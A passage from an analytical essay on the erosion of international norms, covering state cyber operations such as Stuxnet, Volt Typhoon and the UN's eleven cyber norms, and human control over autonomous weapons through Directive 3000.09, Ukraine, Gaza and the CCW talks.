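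Iran did learn practical lessons. In August 2012 it destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. A 2013 US National Security Agency (NSA) document, published by The Intercept (2015), notes that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack four months earlier and that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn" from others. Iran also flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. According to International Business Times' *Edward Snowden documents*, the NSA regarded this as retaliation for Western activity against Iran's nuclear programme.

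This is good evidence of imitation, since it comes from an agency with strong reasons not to blame its own side. It is weaker evidence that a norm was eroding, because Iran may have copied a technique and taken revenge without concluding that such attacks were now acceptable. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary expresses doubt that the cyber rivalry between the two countries matters as much as the press suggested. It also quotes the analyst David Rothkopf, who thought that cyberweapons cost so little to use that American officials felt they could not refrain from using them. The low cost would tempt other governments too, even without an American example.

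### The eleven UN norms

States did try to agree on rules for such operations. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, adopted eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. They ask states to:

1. cooperate to make information technology more secure and to prevent harmful practices;
2. consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution;
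3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts;
4. share information and help each other prosecute terrorist and criminal uses;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
6. not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to their legal obligations, that intentionally damages or impairs critical infrastructure;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
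8. respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack;
9. keep supply chains secure and prevent the spread of malicious tools;
10. encourage people to report software flaws responsibly;
11. not harm other states' computer emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks.

The norm on critical infrastructure matters most here because it covers the power, water and communications that civilians depend on. It meets Jurkovich's test of specifying who must refrain from what, but it has two large gaps. First, it prohibits only activity that already breaches a state's legal obligations, and states disagree about what those are. Second, it covers damage and disruption but does not clearly cover breaking into a power company's network to keep access for later use.

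On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms. Hackers cut the power in western Ukraine the same day.

| Operation | Effect | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 and 2016 | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours; a year later, part of Kyiv did for about an hour | The United States charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020; Russia denied involvement |
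| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malicious code spread from Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data worldwide; an American estimate put the damage at $10 billion | Britain, the United States and others blamed Russia in February 2018; Russia denied it |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Satellite modems failed in Ukraine and across Europe as Russia invaded; 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection | The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022 |
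| Volt Typhoon, public since 2023 | Intruders kept hidden access to American power, water, transport and communications networks, without known damage | The United States and allies blame China; China denies it |
| Caracas, January 2026 | The lights went out during the American raid that seized Nicolás Maduro | Donald Trump hinted that the United States had caused the blackout |

Attacks on infrastructure have continued, but until recently almost no government defended them as legitimate. Governments have also become faster to object. The United States took almost five years to bring charges over the 2015 grid attack, while the joint accusation over Viasat came in less than three months. In the Viasat case, the EU complained that Russia had acted contrary to expectations set by all UN members, including Russia. This pattern fits a norm that states often violate but still recognise. However,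 the protests come mostly from Western governments accusing their rivals, and the accused risk little by denying an attack.

American agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to China, had been inside some networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. If they are right, China exploited the gap in the norm by preparing to attack critical infrastructure without yet damaging it. At a closed meeting in Geneva that December, Chinese officials made remarks that American participants reportedly took as an indirect admission, connected to American support for Taiwan. Rivals can exchange threats and learn each other's limits in private, but other states cannot treat such a conversation as evidence of law.

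### States leave the rule book on the shelf

Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany (2018) examined whether states accept the rules in the *Tallinn Manual*, using eleven case studies of cyber operations and official reactions since its first edition appeared in 2013. The cases include the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of Democratic Party emails before the 2016 American election. They found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules and that states' interest in clarifying the law was uneven, but thought a growing need for coordinated responses might eventually make states more receptive.

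The United States condemned the bank attacks strongly but treated them as crimes. It asked other governments for help while the attacks were under way, and in 2016 it charged seven Iranians. According to prosecutors, the seven worked for companies sponsored by the Revolutionary Guards, and one had also gained access to the controls of a small dam near New York. Domestic charges let a government name the culprit without specifying which international rule the other state broke, so it does not commit itself to a rule that might restrict its own operations.

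Some of the standards are themselves secret. Admiral Michael Rogers told the Senate in 2014 that the criteria the United States uses to judge cyber incidents were classified. He expected other nations to define a use of force differently. A classified standard cannot contribute to custom, because other states have no way to accept or reject it.

*On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, Mačák's reply to Efrony and Shany, is more hopeful. Mačák calls cyberspace "underregulated (but not ungoverned)" and sees a critical role for unofficial projects such as the manual in developing the law. This view has some support. France declared in 2019 that a cyberattack on French systems could violate its sovereignty, and the African Union's 2024 common position also treats sovereignty as a binding rule. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, had argued in 2018 that no such specific rule existed. Governments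 can therefore argue about cyber law in public while hiding what they do, and their statements are evidence of opinio juris even without acknowledged practice.

Silence also helps states that want fewer rules. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, argued that many intrusions were publicly known and that states had mostly not objected to them on legal grounds. He concluded from this that customary international law did not generally prohibit such operations, although secret practice had not created a right to conduct them either.

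### The UN talks and American strategy up to 2026

A later UN expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, after a dispute over how self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war apply to cyber operations. All UN members then endorsed the eleven norms again in 2021. In July 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. It decides by consensus, so any large cyber power can block a new rule, as in the CCW. Russia has long wanted a treaty, while the United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law and the voluntary norms.

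Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, found it puzzling that states were discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, which were still largely hypothetical, but had little interest in one on cyberweapons, which already existed and were spreading. This may be partly because states already relied on cyberweapons. A government that uses a secret capability reveals something about it whenever it discusses limits on it. If so, military AI will become harder to regulate as armed forces come to depend on it.

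The United States has meanwhile become more open about attacking in cyberspace. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted "defending forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source before it reaches American networks. Later that year, the New York Times reported that US Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the midterm elections. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to use offensive as well as defensive operations to shape what adversaries do.

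Officials now also hint at particular operations. They told reporters that a cyber operation had hampered Iran's air defences when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. After the raid on Caracas, Trump said the darkness in the city was due to "a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, said Cyber Command had contributed to the raid. Caine also said it had helped disrupt Iranian communications at the start of the 2026 war.

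The remarks about Caracas go further than anything the government said about Stuxnet, but they contain no legal argument for turning off a city's lights. Another state could cite the conduct as a precedent with no stated limit. A boast is harder to reconcile with the norm on critical infrastructure than a denial, because a state that denies an attack at least concedes that such an attack would be wrong.

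### Whether exposure protects a norm

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing secret breaches can harm norms in two ways. In the "pessimism" mechanism, a government learns that more states break a rule than it had thought, and concludes that breaking it would damage its own reputation less. In the "threat" mechanism, it learns that a particular rival has broken the rule and also breaks it to protect itself.

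Their model centers on a well-informed state that supports the rule, called the enforcer. Suppose state A secretly breaks the rule and the enforcer finds out, but state B does not. If the enforcer can force A back into compliance, it should publish what it knows. If it cannot, and B would respond by breaking the rule too, the enforcer is better off hiding A's breach so that only one state breaks the rule.

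Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to test this on American intelligence about nuclear weapons programmes. The United States publicised the efforts of Argentina and Brazil but obscured those of India and Iraq, neither of which was an ally. In a 1975 study, the CIA reasoned that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, others would react to "the suspicion rather than the demonstrated certainty" of a bomb. The same motive may not explain every case, and Carnegie and Carson accept that American relations with Pakistan also mattered.

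The threshold model described earlier gives much the same result if governments respond to the breaches they know about. When a leading state, with a weight of 3 out of 10, secretly breaches the norm, the known share stays at 0 and no other state follows. If a leak reveals the breach, the known share jumps to 0.3 and all seven other states follow in turn.

But Carnegie and Carson recognise that once governments realise the enforcer hides some breaches, they may suspect others that never happened. In the example, if governments come to assume that states making up 30 percent of the weighted total are secretly in breach, the first of them will commit a breach too, even though every state has been complying. Carnegie and Carson suggest that fears of this kind may partly explain why international nuclear inspectors gained stronger powers after 1990.

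Their argument applies less well to Stuxnet than it first appears, because their enforcer hides someone else's breach to save an existing rule. The United States was hiding its own operation, in a field where the rule had yet to form. States need some public disputes to clarify what an emerging norm covers, and they cannot have those disputes about acts that nobody admits. *Revealing the hidden* (2026) examines how unauthorised disclosures can expose such hidden contestation. The Snowden leaks revealed the NSA's view of Iran, but a leaked memo is less useful for clarifying a rule than a legal position that a government will defend.

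States could compromise by sharing evidence confidentially. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that states reveal more about violations to international organisations that can keep the details secret. An inspectorate could confirm a breach without publishing how it was detected. No such body exists for cyber operations, and a state that had committed the breach would have little reason to cooperate.

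### What carries over to military AI

Much military AI would be even harder to observe than Stuxnet was. Outside experts could analyze Stuxnet because copies of it had reached computers worldwide. Software that ranks targets normally stays on the attacker's own computers, and the people under attack see only the missile. A foreign government may know who fired the missile, but it cannot detect a lack of human control and so cannot protest about it.

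Visible attacks can also be hard to attribute. According to a Hoover Institution essay, cyberweapons, drones and autonomous weapons all let the attacker stay far away and leave few traces. Their precision can spare civilians, but it also makes an attack easier to deny. The essay describes attribution of cyber operations as improving, but often too slow to guide an immediate response.

The Hoover essay predicted that drones and autonomous weapons would spread slowly because they need factories, sensors and satellite navigation, whereas a cyberweapon is only software. The rapid spread of armed drones has since undermined that prediction. Many governments now own aircraft that could become more autonomous through a software update, which a supplier could deliver without a visible arms shipment. Similarly, Langner argued in 2013, when about 30 countries had offensive cyber programmes, that although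 Stuxnet was designed for a single plant, its tactics would work against others.

Stuxnet also came close to being an autonomous weapon. It had to recognise its target and start the attack without a connection to anyone outside Natanz. According to Langner, the attackers had no technical means of switching it off once it had infected the plant's controllers. The New York Times described an American debate about whether to continue the campaign after the code had escaped, but by then the attackers could no longer stop part of it.

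## Setting standards through design and use: autonomous weapons

Years before diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons, Stuxnet's programmers decided how much human control their code would allow. Every weapons programme involves similar but less dramatic decisions. An engineer decides how many seconds an operator gets to stop a launch, a procurement office accepts the design, and crews learn to trust the recommendation on the screen. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that such routines can settle what level of human control is normal before governments agree on what it should be.

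### How a routine becomes a standard

Research on norms, including Finnemore and Sikkink's model, mostly studies open argument. Bode and Huelss think this research overlooks the standards that develop through practices, which they define as "patterned actions in social context". Testing a swarm of drones and training a crew to fire when the software recommends it are both practices.

Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is legally or morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation. Protecting human rights is a fundamental norm, while obeying orders, acting efficiently and defeating the enemy are procedural norms. They argue that procedures can shape principles as well as put them into effect, which is the role scholars usually assume procedures have. If "human control" has no agreed meaning, for example, the procedures in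 use define it. Procedures also attract less moral argument than principles do, so a principle can change in this way without much public debate.

The process starts with a practical advantage. Software can handle more information than a person, and a weapon that doesn't wait for an operator is faster and harder to jam. Once one armed force has this advantage, its rivals and allies fear falling behind. The case for these weapons can then spread from the military to the public, because voters care about the lives of their own soldiers even if they care little about efficiency. Bode and Huelss see this sequence in the American drone campaign, which won wide public support while its legality was still disputed.

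Some procedural norms work against autonomy. Armed forces depend on control, and many officers dislike handing it to software. The US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. The theory therefore explains how practice can set a standard, but not how much human control that standard will require.

### What the operator still decides

Air defence made it ordinary for a machine to decide when to fire. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship about 67 seconds after it appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away. In that time the crew has to detect it, make sure it isn't a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and fire. If several missiles arrive together, the crew can't do this by hand. Systems such as the American Aegis and Patriot can therefore detect, track and classify incoming objects and, in an automatic mode, fire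 at them. The operator decides beforehand when to turn this mode on and what rules the software will apply, and can stop it from firing once it is on. The American analyst Paul Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences of this general kind by the mid-2010s.

Fast machines are hard to supervise. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew had only moments to question the classification. A Pentagon advisory board later concluded that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board recommended closer human control, but the automatic mode stayed in service.

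People also make mistakes largely on their own. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Supporters of autonomy can fairly point out that leaving a decision to humans doesn't guarantee it will be a good one.

Loitering munitions extended autonomous attack beyond defence. They fly over an area until they find a target, then destroy themselves by crashing into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, detects enemy radars by their signals and dives at them. The operator chooses the area and the time of launch, and the munition finds the particular radar. Its successor, the HAROP, also carries a camera so that an operator can guide it. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, nonetheless advertises that it "searches,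 finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets" autonomously. Bode and Huelss cite media reports that Azerbaijan hit a bus with a HAROP in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, but those reports do not establish whether an operator or the munition chose the bus.

Many of these weapons can switch between modes. South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun that has been used on the border with North Korea, has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system. In theory it could select and shoot a person on its own, but it is unclear how easily its crew could put it into that mode. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some American weapons can act autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. For these weapons, human control depends on a policy that a government can withdraw without buying or building anything new.

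| Type of weapon or software | What the machine does | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Flies and sends back pictures | Whom to attack and when |
| "Fire and forget" missile | Homes in on a target that a person has chosen | The target and the moment of launch |
| Drone with guidance for the final approach | Follows the chosen target after the radio link fails | The target, but usually not whether to break off |
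| AI decision-support system | Proposes or ranks targets | Whether to approve each one, in the time available |
| Air defence in automatic mode | Detects, classifies and fires | When to turn it on, its rules, and whether to stop it |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Searches for a target and attacks it | The area, the time and the type of target |

The stages in the table did not replace one another in sequence. Navies had automatic air defences before anyone had armed a modern drone, and some of the newest systems formally leave every decision to a person. But an army that already counts choosing an area as human control over a radar-hunting munition can easily argue the same for one that hunts vehicles. Extending the argument to munitions that hunt people would be harder, because a radar emits a distinctive signal and is nearly always a military object, while a person's appearance may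 reveal little about whether they are fighting.

### Whether practice alone can make a norm

Lawyers object to the idea of norms from below because a practice without a claim of legal right is mere usage. A navy that turns on its automatic mode is usually responding to the speed of missiles, not asserting a right. Bode and Huelss accept this objection for customary law. In their view, even drone strikes showed neither enough consistent practice nor the necessary opinio juris, and far fewer states have advanced autonomous weapons.

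Some of the procedural norms that Bode and Huelss describe are only habits or competitive pressures under Jurkovich's definition of a norm, which requires a shared sense of "ought". An army that automates a weapon because automation makes it work better may feel no duty to do so, and nobody condemns armies for failing to automate.

These objections refute the claim that routine use creates a legal right, but not the narrower claim that it changes what an existing expectation means in practice. Most governments already say that people should control the use of force, and routine use can reduce how much control that is taken to require. If every navy describes an operator with a few seconds to press a stop button as being in control, a diplomat who wants a stricter definition has to explain why all those navies are wrong.

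The common-cause problem also applies here, because all navies face the same fast missiles and would probably have automated their defences whichever of them did it first. Precedent matters more when an armed force also uses the need for speed to justify automating attacks on people or vehicles, where the physical need is often weaker.

Another legal argument is that autonomous weapons don't breach any rule. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. These duties apply to people rather than weapons, and no treaty requires a person to make a new judgment about each target. A commander who knows that an area contains only enemy warships could make the necessary judgment for the whole operation before launch. Bode and Huelss themselves describe deploying autonomous weapons as "legally permissible".

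Critics of this argument answer that a judgment can go out of date. An officer may have checked at noon that a road was empty of civilians, but a bus may be there when a munition arrives at one o'clock. The critics conclude that existing duties limit how far ahead and over how large an area an officer can decide, even though those duties don't mention human judgment over each target. This answer is convincing for towns but much less so for the open sea. It also means that the dispute will mostly be about how to apply the law of war, since both sides can accept that law and still disagree about how long a commander's judgment stays valid.

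### Directive 3000.09

The most influential attempt to write down such a standard is an internal American policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, contrary to a common belief, American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons.

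The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon counts as supervised if an operator can watch and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Critics cited by Bode and Huelss call the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons a "distinction without difference", because it depends on target selection, which the 2012 directive didn't properly define.

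Developers must design all these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. An officer who sends a loitering munition into an area for two hours could satisfy this standard without seeing what it hits.

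Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the revised text changed "shall" to "will", which sounds more like a forecast than an obligation. A Pentagon official replied that the change only followed the department's style guide.

The review process sets more specific requirements than the phrase does. Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop and request the operator's input. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

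Senior officials must also approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and Congress now requires the department to report any such waiver.

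The exemptions support Bode and Huelss's theory rather well. From the start, the directive exempted supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they don't select people as targets. The Pentagon wrote its policy around a practice already decades old. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that no weapon had needed the senior review as of 2019. The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense described it as imposing no major new limits on developers. The review requirement may still have an effect, because a contractor might avoid a design that would require review.

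Part of the American definition seems to have spread beyond the United States. Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the provisional definition CCW experts agreed on by consensus in November 2024 resembles the one in the directive, since both depend on whether a weapon selects and engages a target without human intervention. The resemblance doesn't prove that the experts borrowed it. The directive's phrase about human judgment has spread less among allies. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, finds three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, so an Australian officer may work with allies who describe their duties differently.

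### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to American policy.

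Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former marine, warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that such an incident might lead an ally to withdraw access to its bases, which would give an adversary a reason to manipulate the weapons to cause one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead proposes that an update treat the software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close an important gap, because an AI decision-support system may affect more attacks than any single autonomous weapon yet escape a review meant for weapons.

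Congress, meanwhile, may turn a phrase from the Pentagon's 2012 policy into law without defining it. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would look like, though it would make some testing rules binding and require reports of incidents. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, adds that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

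The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will make many of the practical decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026, and *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. It would bring scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would set up its own component.

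The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a candidate for commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

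The command's name suggests a bigger change in human control than its mission does. The memo focuses on building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and a person can pilot such systems remotely. The command matters to the norm because it would influence both what the services buy and how they train, and so could make one level of supervision routine across all of them.

The offices meant to check this work are small by comparison. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI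 guidelines. Bode and Huelss's theory leads us to expect this. Officers under pressure to deliver weapons follow the working routine, and the written principle is adapted to it or goes unread.

### What is established about current wars

A maker may exaggerate what a weapon can do alone to win sales, an army to frighten its opponent, and an opponent to portray the other side as reckless. Libya provides an example. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a human target by itself or killed anyone that way, but newspapers described its use as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The manufacturer insisted that an operator had to approve the attack.

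In Ukraine, the best-established form of autonomy is guidance for the last part of a drone's flight. Jammers near a target cut the radio link between the drone and its pilot, so the pilot marks the target on screen and software steers the drone to it. A person still chooses the target, but may be unable to change that choice if a civilian appears. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a commentary by a journalist who worked alongside Ukrainian drone units, attributes 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties to drones. It also reports that human operators still authorised strikes in May 2025.

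The stronger claims come from interested parties. Ukraine has said that its Avengers platform can identify targets in 2.2 seconds, which describes recognition rather than a decision to attack. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, said in 2025 that Russia was using exploding drones that found and struck targets without an operator. Beskrestnov knows the equipment well, but a wrecked drone may be evidence only that its computer could select a target, not that the crew had switched that function on.

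In Gaza, Israel has acknowledged using software called the Gospel to help produce targets quickly. The Israeli magazine +972 published a more serious account in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. It reported that Lavender, a system that assessed whether individuals belonged to armed groups, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said Lavender was a database that helped analysts compare intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently.

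Human review of each target can shrink even if no one decides to abolish it. Suppose an officer must approve every proposed target, and ten officers each spend eight hours a day reviewing them, or 4,800 minutes in total. If analysts propose 50 targets a day, the officers have 96 minutes for each. If software proposes 5,000, the same officers have slightly less than one minute for each. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of human control.

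NOTUS reports that the US armed forces also used AI-enabled systems in their 2026 operations in Venezuela and Iran. A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab drew attention to the targeting software, but that attention isn't evidence that software chose the school. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a September congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control when AI reduces the time available to intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any of the large general-purpose models at the centre of its dispute with the AI company Anthropic within autonomous weapons.

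| War | Well established | Claimed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Ukrainian forces | Software guides drones to targets that pilots have chosen | The speed and independence of newer systems |
| Ukraine, Russian forces | Large-scale use of drones and loitering munitions | That some choose and strike targets without an operator |
| Gaza | Israel used software to propose targets | How carefully officers reviewed each proposal |
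| Iran, 2026 | American forces used AI-enabled systems | Whether software contributed to particular mistakes |

China is harder to assess because it has fought no recent war in which others could observe its weapons. Bode and Huelss list it among the countries that develop autonomous weapons. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the American defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous. Because he was a rival official repeating manufacturers' claims, his statement is poor evidence of what the drones could do, though it is good evidence of how they were marketed. China may still influence practice through exports, as it did with armed drones, because its customers will decide how to use what they buy.

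### Responding in kind

An army that observes a restraint its enemy has abandoned may lose lives as a result. AI Frontiers describes Russian soldiers who attacked in Ukrainian uniforms, used civilian vehicles and wore civilian clothes to avoid drones. In response, Ukraine reportedly changed its drone training so that crews treated relatively ambiguous targets as threats. Illia, a soldier in the National Guard, said Ukrainians should not tolerate methods that violate the norms of war and "must respond accordingly". Illia had also seen AI guidance lock onto a vehicle regardless of whether it was civilian.

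Russian troops disguised fighters as civilians, a violation unrelated to autonomy. This weakened the duty to distinguish between the two and put pressure on Ukrainian crews to take less care over whom they attacked. Percy and Sandholtz argue that related norms help sustain each other, but here the failure of one norm made another harder to keep.

Under the law of war, an enemy's crimes don't excuse harming civilians, because otherwise a single breach could release everyone from the duty to protect them. Human control over weapons has no such safeguard. No binding rule specifies how much control each attack requires, so an army that reduces it in response to its enemy isn't clearly breaking any rule.

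If two armies would each keep a pilot in charge of every strike as long as the other did, reliable evidence about the enemy's conduct could preserve that restraint. But only a penalty or a change in the technology would help if each would gain from autonomy whatever the other did. Ukraine looks more like the second case, because jamming makes autonomous guidance useful even against an enemy whose drones are all piloted. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, says the country puts effectiveness before ethical questions and has no regulation limiting military AI.

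The interviews come from one side of the war and can't show how many soldiers share Illia's view. Others wanted limits on AI: Vasyl, who commanded a drone unit, thought it should only guide munitions to coordinates that people had programmed, and a soldier named Danilo said that a human "must necessarily participate in all processes". Evidently, people can still believe in the norm even when they face the strongest pressure to drop it.

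### Smaller wars as precedents

This evidence complicates the idea that leading states drive the erosion of norms. Azerbaijan used the HAROP in battle, and fighters in Libya used the Kargu-2, in wars that drew modest attention from the great powers. Much richer states now learn from Ukraine. The Ukrainian politician Oleksandra Ustinova tells foreign partners that a drone nobody has tested in Ukraine is "still just a toy". NATO has opened a joint training centre with Ukrainian soldiers, and Britain drew on lessons from the war for its StormShroud drone.

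Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on war between great powers. They study other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller one. Such wars serve as testing grounds for military AI, and the results spread to other armed forces and speed up competition between the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues name the erosion of norms as one of five factors that recur across the dangers they examine. They judge the direction of these effects but not their size.

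Skill and routine can spread even when advanced software doesn't. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and that people linked to cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The growth began before those reports, so Ukraine can't have caused most of it. So far, human skill has spread rather than knowledge of AI.

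A smaller state's use of a weapon shows that the weapon is effective and gives other crews a procedure to copy, but it probably does less than a leading state's use to make that procedure respectable. If the United States, Britain and Germany buy weapons that soldiers developed under desperate conditions and then use them in wars of choice, they make an emergency measure standard practice outside emergencies.

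### How far the norm has weakened

Military use of autonomy and AI has clearly spread, though how far depends on the practice. Automatic air defence is common, loitering munitions have reached many armies, and at least Israel and the United States have used AI to help select targets in war. Nobody has publicly established that weapons that choose human targets without an operator have spread as widely.

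States openly defend much of this. The United States argued in a 2018 paper that automated target selection could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians, and Directive 3000.09 does not rule out autonomous weapons. Israel defends its software as a tool for analysts. Both governments say that their practice includes human judgment, and neither claims that machines may kill people without it. They therefore dispute what the norm requires rather than whether it is valid.

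Senators, campaigners and some of the soldiers who use the weapons also continue to demand limits. Many of the arguments now concern how much time, information and authority a person needs. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account, such arguments could strengthen the norm by making it clearer. But somebody has to settle them first, and at present armed forces do so case by case, through individual purchases and training manuals.

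The evidence suggests that the norm of human control is changing rather than disappearing. People still expect a human to be in charge, but that can now mean setting the area where a weapon can operate, supervising a machine or approving a name on a list. A government accused of letting software choose its targets still answers that a person approved the strike, and so accepts that human approval matters. That answer is also easy to give, because outsiders can rarely check how carefully the person reviewed the target.

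## Refusing to negotiate or endorse rules

Governments have not agreed on a text that defines human control, so armed forces can settle its meaning through purchases and training manuals. A leading state can prolong this without using a weapon. It can block a consensus decision, vote against a resolution, decline to sign a declaration, or lose interest in a text it used to promote.

States have no general duty to negotiate treaties or endorse declarations, so refusing to do so is not a violation. Refusal can still weaken an emerging norm, because it leaves governments without an agreed definition of a violation while armies buy the weapons and get used to them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW's expert talks on autonomous weapons, warned in March 2026, "We will be overtaken by technological developments" (bdnews24, 2026).

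### How one party can stop the other 127

The CCW's text allows negotiations to start without unanimity. Under Article 8, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), any party can propose a new protocol, and a majority, currently 65 of the 128 parties, can convene a conference to negotiate it. In practice, CCW meetings decide by consensus, which they take to mean that nobody objects. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office writes that this practice has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Many other international bodies can at least settle procedural disputes by vote.

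A rule like this blocks even very popular proposals. Suppose each of the 128 parties independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28 percent, so the proposal would fail nearly three times out of four. Real governments influence each other, so this figure is not a forecast, but it shows why supporters of a treaty gain little by winning over one more state.

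Consensus also protects opponents from blame. Once one state has objected, the others that dislike the proposal can stay silent and get the same result.

There is still a serious argument for deciding by consensus. Consensus gives the states that build autonomous weapons a reason to keep attending, and a treaty on these weapons would achieve much less without them. It has also produced a few texts that all of them accepted.

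### What the CCW agreed before 2026

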